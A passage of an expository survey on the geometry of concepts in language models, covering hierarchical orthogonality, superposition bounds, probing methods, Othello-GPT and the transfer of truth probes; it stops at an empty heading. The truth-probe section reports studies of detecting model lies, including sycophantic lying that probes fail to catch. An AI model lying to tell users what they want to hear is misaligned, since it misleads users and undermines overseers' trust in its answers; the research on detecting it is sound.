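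Their definition of a linear representation is stricter than the earlier one. Adding the animal vector to the final activation must raise the probability that the next word is an animal without changing the relative odds of different animals. A vector that also made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle" would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This requirement implies that all animal words have the same dot product with the animal direction. The contrast between any two of them, such as "cat" and "dog", is a concept subordinate to "animal", so the animal direction must have a dot product of zero with the difference of their unembedding vectors. All non-animal words also share one dot product with it, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. The gap between the two values gives the concept a natural length, so it becomes a vector that one can add and subtract.

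Two geometric results follow. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, corresponds to a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. If the model can give the members any probabilities it likes, the shape is a simplex: a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four. The other result is hierarchical orthogonality:

v(animal) is at right angles to v(mammal) − v(animal)

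The step from "animal" to "mammal", v(mammal) − v(animal), changes the odds of mammals against other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect those odds, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to this step under the causal inner product. The animal vector is likewise perpendicular to v(bird) − v(mammal), and the step from plant to animal is perpendicular to the step from mammal to bird.

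For the tests, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For each one they fitted a vector on 70% of its words, with a method that looks for a direction along which the members have nearly equal values. Measured along that vector, with the expected value for members scaled to 1, the held-out 30% came out close to 1 for most categories and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words dropped to about 0 as well. The cosine between a parent and the step to its child was also close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies. With the ordinary dot product it wasn't. LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results for nouns. (The section on intervention studies describes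 mathematical concepts for which hierarchical orthogonality fails.)

They also measured how adding a parent contrast to the final activation changes the odds. The figures are mean changes in log odds over all pairs of words, with standard deviations.

| Contrast added | Effect on that contrast | Lower-level contrast | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
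| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages in the last column are near zero, as predicted, but the theorem requires zero for each pair of words. A standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically shift by a factor of about three. The theory is therefore accurate for category averages but only rough for individual words.

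### How much of the orthogonality is automatic

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles and polytopes would appear in almost any data. They ran the published code on categories that shouldn't have the predicted geometry. In a set of emotions, the vectors for joy and sadness came out perpendicular, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. They also tested nonsense categories, including one that begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to an earlier post on the same experiments, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The nonsense categories also gave right angles and simplices, and so did the animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random numbers.

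Part of the explanation is that random directions in a space of n dimensions are almost perpendicular when n is large. The cosine between two of them has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096. Whitening brings real vectors closer to this random case because it makes the vocabulary vary equally in every direction. The simplices need even less explanation, because any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle.

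This considerably weakens the earlier result on LLaMA-2. The gender and country-to-capital directions are nearly perpendicular after whitening, but the same would be expected of two arbitrary directions. Departures from a right angle, such as the blocks of related verb concepts, are better evidence of meaning because they don't arise by chance.

Hierarchical orthogonality can be explained by the child's words being a subset of the parent's, but not by high dimension alone. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular like two random vectors of equal length, the step from parent to child would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, rather than a cosine near 0. Park and colleagues saw this kind of departure from 0 when they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category.

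*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are mutually perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". With tokens of length one and each category's vector equal to the average of its members, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with the lant vector a is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so

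v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle holds although the categories mean nothing. (The post itself uses sums instead of averages. The dot product would then be 1 − 3 = −2, but the argument works once one takes averages.)

Park and colleagues address this objection in the conference version of the hierarchy paper. In an appendix, they give essentially the same derivation and confirm that shuffled unembedding vectors also produce the right angle when all the words are used. They then picked 70% of the words separately for each category, so that some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from those used for "animal". The cosine of the angle stayed close to 0 with Gemma's real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. That is roughly the value expected for random vectors, which is about −0.24 when a child category has half as many words as its parent.

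The real vectors pass because a mammal word left out of the animal sample still extends about as far along the animal direction as the sampled words do. Nonsense categories lack this regularity. The main finding is therefore the generalization to held-out words, and the right angle follows from it. Plots that fit and display the same words, like the animal plots that Golechha and colleagues imitated, can't be used to distinguish real categories from nonsense ones. The vectors for the sibling categories mammal and bird, which share no words by construction, were also similar in Gemma, and this similarity vanished after shuffling, which supports the same reading.

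The complaint about joy and sadness is less convincing. In this framework, "is a joy word" and "is a sadness word" are separate features, each with the value zero for unrelated words. The contrast between them is the difference of their vectors, and the features themselves don't have to be opposite. Golechha and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a word pair doesn't determine a concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards.

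The hierarchy in the vectors may also have a simpler source than the theory suggests. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear near one another. Words close together in WordNet co-occur more often. The paper's conference version starts from this premise and proves, under mild conditions, that the directions of greatest variation in word2vec embeddings (an older kind of word vector) separate the broad branches of WordNet's tree first and then the finer ones. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors show the same order. On this account, a hierarchy can shape the space even if no concept vectors are exactly perpendicular.

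The theory remains difficult to extend to earlier layers because whitening uses the unembedding vectors, which exist only at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a linear map from the activation of a child concept at one layer to the activation of its parent at a later layer. This method also works for names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent concept is "baseball player".

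### Why training might favour directions

None of the theorems so far explains why a concept should have a direction in the first place. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons, both within a simplified model of language. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world consists of m yes-or-no concepts, which may depend on one another according to a graph.
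- Every token corresponds to exactly one combination of concept values, so one can read all the concepts off the token.
- A text fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.
- The next token depends on the text only through the concepts that the text fixes.
- Each kind of text and each token has its own vector, which training can adjust freely. There are no layers and no attention.

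The first reason applies when concepts are independent. Suppose the model has learned the correct odds of male against female, and these odds are the same for every text that leaves gender open. If two tokens differ only in gender, the dot product of the difference between their vectors with the vector of each such text equals the log odds. This dot product is therefore the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Since the gender differences have the same dot products with all these texts, they have the same component in the space the texts span. They are therefore parallel within that space, but may differ outside it.

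Exactly constant odds are too much to ask of real language, so the second reason relies on gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting the vectors to reduce the prediction error. Consider a text that settles the concept. The correct probability of every token with the wrong value is then zero, and softmax can only approach zero as the gap between scores grows without limit. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training objective. If f₁ is the vector of a text that fixes the concept as present and f₀ that of a text that fixes it as absent, each difference Δ contributes

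exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

The same two terms apply to every Δ for a given concept, whatever the other concepts are. As training continues, Δ keeps growing, its starting value matters less, and its direction approaches a limit that depends only on f₁ and f₀. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two such differences tends to 1. They also prove that if the text vectors train at the same time, and all vectors start perpendicular and equally long, f₁ − f₀ ends up in the same direction as the Δs. Reading and steering directions would then be the same even under the ordinary dot product.

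Another theorem applies to two concepts that are unconnected in the graph. Learning the value of one doesn't change the odds of the other, so when the text fixes the value of the first, the text vector changes in a direction perpendicular to the token difference for the second. If text and token directions coincide, the token directions of the two concepts are also perpendicular.

The gradient-descent theorems leave out all texts that fix several concepts at once, and they describe a limit that finite training only approaches. Simulations with the full objective give some evidence about what the proofs omit. In randomly generated worlds of three to seven concepts, the average cosine between token differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, and the average between token and text differences was between 0.97 and 0.99. Linearity also held when some combinations of concepts were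 missing from training, and training with Adam gave a similar pattern.

In the simulations, concepts that depended on each other in the graph also ended up nearly perpendicular, given enough dimensions. This result goes beyond the theory and complicates it, because it means that a right angle between two concepts is not evidence that they are independent.

LLaMA-2 only partly matches the predictions. Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between 150 French sentences and their Spanish translations, then compared this average with the 27 word-pair directions. The average aligned best with related language concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. They note that the assumption of one token per combination of concepts may fail in real models. Their theoretical model doesn't include an architecture, so it can't show that transformers work this way,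 but it does show that next-token prediction can produce linear structure even without assumptions about the architecture.

### What equal predictions imply

Another group of theorems concerns how much of the geometry is determined by a model's predictions. As described in the previous section, Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under the diversity condition, identical predictions determine the final activations up to an invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues dropped the requirements of equal width and diversity. For example, if a model has three-dimensional activations but its unembedding differences all lie in a plane, it has what they call an effective complexity of 2 and can make exactly the same predictions as a two-dimensional model. Their theorem relates only the parts of the two models that affect the scores, which again differ by an invertible linear map.

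This is the basis of the all-or-none result. One linear property it covers is a form of probing in which the model supplies the labels. For example, the question "Is the text written in English?" is appended to many texts, which are then split into two groups by whether the model's most likely next token is "yes". The property holds if a linear rule can sort the activations of the original texts, without the question, into the same two groups. Under the theorem's conditions, if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that any model has it.

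Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the predictions to concepts directly. Their concepts are discrete variables with any number of values, which generate both the text and the next token. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they don't require that one can read every concept off the token. If the model predicts perfectly and meets the diversity condition, they show that approximately

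h = A · [log P(c₁ | text), log P(c₂ | text), …] + b

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The final activation is thus a linear function of how probable each combination is, given the text. Two texts that differ in one concept differ in these log probabilities, and A turns that difference into a displacement of the activation.

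The approximation needs three more conditions. The text and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts. The probabilities of the concepts given a single token must differ only slightly between the tokens used in the proof. Given the text as well, those probabilities must be almost the same whichever of these tokens comes next. The second condition is awkward because the matrix A consists of the same differences that this condition requires to be small, multiplied by the inverse of a matrix of unembedding differences. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families.

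The formula computes the activation from the concept probabilities, whereas a probe has to recover a concept from the activation. Thirty yes-or-no concepts already have more than a billion combinations, which A compresses into a few thousand coordinates. Many different sets of probabilities must therefore produce the same activation, so a probe may or may not be able to recover a given concept.

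## Counting arguments about how many directions fit

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. A model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream presumably tracks far more than 4,096 features of text, so if each feature has its own direction, some directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it, which researchers call interference. How many features a layer can store depends on how much interference the rest of the network can tolerate.

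### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W, which squeezes it into fewer dimensions, and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of learned constants, and column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

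Without the ReLU, a network with n dimensions keeps the n most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity, the fraction of time that a feature is zero. In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

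Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why storing two features in opposite directions is efficient. Suppose two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores only the number h = f₁ − f₂. It restores the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first is on, h is 1 and the restored values are (1, 0). If only the second is on, h is −1 and they are (0, 1). The network makes an error only when both are on, because they cancel and it restores both as 0. The expected squared error is therefore 2p², or 0.005 for p = 0.05. Storing one feature perfectly and always restoring the other as 0 gives an error of p, which is ten times as large for p = 0.05. Storing both features in h gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the alternative is to restore the dropped feature as its average instead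 of 0.

A linear readout can't take advantage of this arrangement. The first feature is 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1, and no straight line through those points also gives 1 at h = 1. For every p, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, while the ReLU readout explains 95% at p = 0.05. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Features that point in opposite directions don't need to have opposite meanings. In the basic experiments they were statistically independent, and they shared a line because ReLU removes negative interference without adding error when only one feature is active. Features that never occurred together were especially likely to be opposite each other.

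The network also arranged features in triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, often with each group at right angles to the rest. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have pairwise cosines of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from one where none are active. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

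### How interference adds up

Such careful arrangements are unnecessary in larger spaces, because random directions there are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d in size. Suppose two vectors each have d coordinates, chosen independently at random to be +1/√d or −1/√d, so that both vectors have length 1. Their dot product is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d. Each term has variance 1/d², so the sum has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within one degree of a right angle. When there are many more directions than dimensions, no arrangement can bring their mean squared cosine much below the 1/d that random directions give.

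If we read feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction, the result is

reading = x(i) + sum of x(j) · cos(i, j) over the other active features j

Suppose 100 unrelated features are active, each with strength 1. The sum then has 100 terms with a typical size of 1/64 and random signs, so they partly cancel. Their variances add up to 100/4,096, which gives a typical error of 10/64, or about 0.16. If all 100 terms had the same sign, the error would be 100/64, or about 1.56, which is larger than the signal of 1.

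| Other active features | Error with random signs | Error if all signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 15.6 |

Random errors grow with the square root of the number of active features, while errors that share a sign grow in proportion to it.

Noise of 0.16 can cause many false alarms, because a model may have very many features to read. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so about 1 in 1,500 absent features would exceed it by chance, or about 700 in a million. With 20 active features instead of 100, the noise falls to 0.07 and false alarms practically disappear.

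The total number of features is much less of a constraint. By a standard inequality for sums of random signs, the probability that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine beyond ±μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). So 4,096 dimensions can fit at least 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all stay within ±0.1. Allowing cosines up to ±0.2 raises that minimum to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

### Bounds for linear readouts

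Small cosines between pairs don't settle whether one can recover a sum of many features. Garg and colleagues, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this into a precise question with their distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility. The activation is a sum z(1)·a(1) + … + z(m)·a(m), where z(i) is the strength of feature i and a(i) is its representation vector. Each feature also has a probe vector b(i), whose dot product with the activation must be within ε of z(i). They require this for every input with at most k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and ask how large the width d must be. The answer lies between two bounds:

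- A width of C · k² · log m is enough.
- A width of at least c · (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary.

The factors C and c depend only on the permitted error ε. The lower bound also requires m to be greater than 5k³/ε².

The upper bound comes from using random directions as both representation and probe vectors. If no cosine exceeds ε/k, then k active features cause a total error of at most k · ε/k = ε, even if all the errors share a sign. Random directions meet this condition once d is about 4k²·ln(m)/ε². For a million features and a permitted error of 0.5, a width of 4,096 therefore guarantees success with up to 4 active features. Guaranteeing success with 100 would take 2.2 million dimensions, more than giving each feature its own dimension. The earlier figure of 0.16 for 100 active features is much more favourable because it describes a typical set of features, while the guarantee covers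 the worst possible set.

The lower bound has to rule out every design, including those whose probe vectors differ from the representation vectors. The proof has four steps:

1. Make a table with m rows and m columns in which the entry in row i and column j is b(i) · a(j), the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since all the vectors have d coordinates, the table has at most d linearly independent rows.
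2. A theorem by Alon (2003) shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If d is too small, every group of about m/4k features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw each feature as a point and connect the pairs that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections such a network must have, implies that there are a great many. At least one probe must then receive interference above ε/k from 2k different features.
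4. At least k of those 2k errors share a sign. Activating just those k features produces a total error above ε, so the design fails.

Nonlinear methods need much less width than a linear readout. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k · log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery. The method picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width this method needs, but roughly quadruples the width a linear readout needs.

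A transformer layer can't run such a search in one step. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a threshold or a ReLU after the linear readout doesn't remove the near-quadratic dependence on k. This is compatible with ReLU's success in the toy model, where the network only had to keep the average error low and could fail on rare combinations.

Storing features is also easier than computing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a theorem by Adler and Shavit (2024) about features that are true when two others are both true. The number of such features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width d. But a network design with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can compute every possible list of these features only if the lists are no longer than about d²/log d. A network built for one particular list may do better, but we probably can't infer much from the exponential counts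 about how many features real layers compute.

### What the bounds leave open about angles

Accurate reading requires each feature's representation vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but not to their representation vectors. The bounds therefore don't imply that features must be nearly perpendicular to one another. For example, "cat" could have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" could have (1, 1), at 45 degrees to it. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" would still recover both features perfectly.

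Garg and colleagues show that this can go to extremes. In a simplified version of their construction, each feature starts with a random unit vector that serves as both its representation vector and its probe. We then add two coordinates, which are (3, 0) for every representation vector and (0, 3) for every probe. The readings don't change, because the new coordinates add nothing to the dot product of a probe with a representation vector. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while each feature's representation vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe.

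Such geometry requires long vectors. If all vectors have a length of at most 1 and the permitted error approaches zero, each feature's representation and probe vectors must coincide, and the vectors of different features must be perpendicular. This conclusion weakens quickly as the limits on length and error loosen. With lengths up to 1.1 and an error of 0.1, the theorem only guarantees that cosines between representation vectors stay below about 0.8. Near-orthogonality in a trained model therefore has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the number of features.

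Real features also occur together in patterns, unlike the random ones in these calculations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a version of the toy model on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of text. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network restore them. "December" helped restore "Christmas", and in 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the network restored that word better with the surrounding words than without them. The twelve months formed a circle, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance. Errors that share a sign are therefore not always harmful, because related words can be evidence for one another.

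The number of dimensions also affected the arrangement. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features with circular correlations. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, as opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve.

### Overlap in trained language models

Researchers can measure interference exactly in a toy model because they chose its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this isn't possible in real models, because their true features are unknown. Measurements in real models therefore have to use substitutes.

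Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated every vocabulary token as a feature. In four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the mean squared cosine between unembedding vectors fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, the same rate as for random directions. The width-dependent part of the prediction error also fell roughly as 1/d, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which they attribute to interference. The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't identify the mechanism. The cosines are also limited evidence, because they depend on an arbitrary shift of the unembedding vectors, and their mean square could easily be near 1/d even if a minority of features overlapped strongly.

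Such overlaps appear among concepts that people associate with each other. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard in the middle layers of two Llama models. They computed a vector for each scale by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The cosines between these vectors closely followed the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. Three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 vectors in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the vectors had been perpendicular, any three directions would have accounted for about 9%. Part of the overlap may come from the choice of words, since "beautiful" is also a word of praise. But the overlap also affects the models' output,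 since steering along one scale shifted ratings on others roughly in proportion to the cosine.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) placed a sparse autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. This auxiliary network learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of, in this case, 65,536. The directions overlapped less when training penalized overlap. After they trained the language model further with the autoencoder in place, its accuracy on mathematical word problems was about the same with and without the penalty. This shows that the directions learned without the penalty could have overlapped less, but not that they overlapped more than random directions would.

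In a dictionary this large, even the small overlaps between random directions add up. Miller and colleagues bound the side effects of changing one feature by a quantity that includes the sum of its squared cosines with all the others. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that sum is about 16. Raising one feature by 1 would shift the reading of each other feature by only about 1/64, but the squares of those shifts would add up to about 16, compared with 1 for the intended change.

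Researchers disagree about whether removing the overlap would improve a model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that forcing features apart may distort the concepts if their overlap reflects real relationships in meaning. The result on word problems doesn't rule this out, since solving them hardly depends on whether "beautiful" lies close to "soft".

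## Probing studies of which concepts can be read linearly

The bounds in the previous section limit how many features a linear readout can recover. Probing studies test which concepts such a readout can recover from the activations of trained models.

### How a probing study works

To test whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, researchers collect statements already labeled true or false. They run the model on each one without changing its weights and record the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last. They then fit a linear probe on part of the collection, choosing weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. They score the probe on the remaining statements and usually repeat the procedure for every layer.

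The held-out statements are essential because a linear probe has one weight for every coordinate of the activation, so with 1,024 coordinates and 400 texts it can normally fit any labels, even random ones. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is usually the accuracy or the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. For quantities such as latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains.

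A probe that is flexible enough can also do well on held-out texts by learning the task itself instead of revealing something in the activations. Lee and colleagues describe how Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a random category for each word. The gap between the real score and the control score, which they called selectivity, indicates how much the activations contribute. Linear probes are popular partly because they have little capacity to learn a task themselves, but they can miss information, as with the two features stored in opposite directions in the previous section. In 2021, White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

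A probe can also succeed for the uninteresting reason that surface features of the text predict the label. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) probed the small model Qwen3-0.6B for the difference between reasoning problems and factual questions. In the first comparison, a classifier that used only prompt length was about 96.5% accurate, because the mathematics problems were longer. Nabi then drew 400 prompts of similar lengths from four datasets. On these, the length classifier was 65% accurate, a probe with random labels 49%, and the real probe 99.75%. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 96%. The real probe beat it by only about 15 prompts out of 400, so it may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

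Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a general measure. (This is a different Garg from the one who proved the bounds on linear readouts.) The floor is the score that a simple description of the input achieves, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

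(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If we set the ceiling to 100%, the headroom is only four percentage points, and Nabi's probe recovers 94% of it.

### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a row between two of the player's own. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and a width of 512, trained only to predict legal next moves from a list of earlier moves, without being given the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, but that linear probes did poorly. The network therefore seemed to represent the state of the board without using directions.

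In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

| Method | Accuracy, lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 34–37% |
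| Guessing the most common state of each square at each move | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

A linear probe can read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and still fail to read its colour, because the colour also depends on whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m · t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activation contains m and t along separate directions, the black discs lie at two opposite corners of a square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white discs lie at the other two. No straight line separates the colours, and the best line gets only three of the four corners right, but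 a non-linear probe can compute the product.

Whether a linear probe can read colour in Othello-GPT depends on how the pieces are labelled and which positions the researcher includes. If black is about to move in every position, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe could read "black" as well as it reads "mine". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed that "my piece" and "your piece" can be read linearly, even in a version of the network with a single layer.

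Garg's floor, unlike the original baselines, helps show whether a probe's accuracy is evidence that the network tracks flips. A classifier that used which player placed each disc, but ignored flips, was right 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white did worse than that, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, against a floor of 81%, which is good evidence that it does.

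Nanda and colleagues concluded that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's formula, though one could also call it a non-linear representation of distance.

### Places, users and truth

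By 2024, researchers had reported linear probes for many concepts. Lee and colleagues list the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and Pythia, and the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia. Marks and Tegmark reported a truth direction in 2023, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. In 2025, researchers added liberal or conservative perspective, in three models with 7 billion parameters.

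Garg reexamined several of these studies by measuring how well the text alone, without the model, predicts the same properties. For places around the world, the short letter sequences in a name explain 61% of the variance in the coordinates, presumably because spelling reveals the language. The published probes for world and US places explained 63–77% of the variance that this text baseline left unexplained. Other results varied widely.

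| What the probe predicts | Floor from the text | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 for Llama-2 7B, 0.36 for Llama-2 70B |
| Attributes of the user (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth of translations, after training on comparisons of numbers (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth of negated translations, after training on statements about cities and their negations (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

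The New York probes show no map of the city beyond what can be inferred from borough names and street numbers. The role-played conversations used to probe for user attributes were written to reveal those attributes, so a high score neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents the user. The evidence is strongest for truth, but only when the training and test statements come from different datasets. This condition matters because wording alone was enough to score 97–99% within the number comparisons, but wording patterns learned from those comparisons don't help judge Spanish translations.

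### How truth probes transfer

Transfer to new data is thus the stricter test, and it also matters for detecting false answers from a model's activations. Results since 2025 are mixed.

Whether a truth probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without negation. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

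This may be the same problem as with Othello. Suppose that an early layer represents only whether the two halves of a statement match, as "Paris" and "France" do. An affirmative statement is true when its halves match, and a negated one is true when they don't, so truth is the product of match and negation if each is coded as +1 or −1. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't separate matching from truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions were more consistent under negation in more capable models, which fits the idea that a model has to compute this product before a linear probe can read it.

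*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Probes trained on seven different datasets mostly failed on each other's data, their directions were mostly close to right angles, and training on a mixture of tasks didn't solve the problem. The failed transfer is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the angles are, because probes at right angles can work on the same data. For example, if two coordinates of the activations in a dataset both contain the truth value, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each read truth perfectly on that dataset.

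*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B transfer between some kinds of data but not others. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four. But these probes did not detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Probes transferred better between sycophantic lying and the other types in base models than in chat models. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data still did well on each of them.

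This last result seems to contradict the failure of mixtures in the 2025 paper, possibly because the two experiments tested different things. The successful probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in its test. Its success shows that one direction can fit them all, but not that a probe would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data. A failed transfer doesn't prove that no common direction exists, because a probe trained on one dataset will also use whatever cues are peculiar to that dataset.

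Researchers disagree about whether language models represent truth along a single direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes one study in which a single direction worked as well as complex probes, another in which small neural networks did better, and a third that found truth spread over several dimensions. It also cites evidence that paraphrases and typos can disrupt truth probes.

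A probe can score lower on new data because the data contain less information about the answer, rather than because of a flaw in the probe or the model. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which he could calculate the highest possible R² exactly. On a different distribution of studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Nobody can calculate this ceiling for real language models.

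### Circles and spirals

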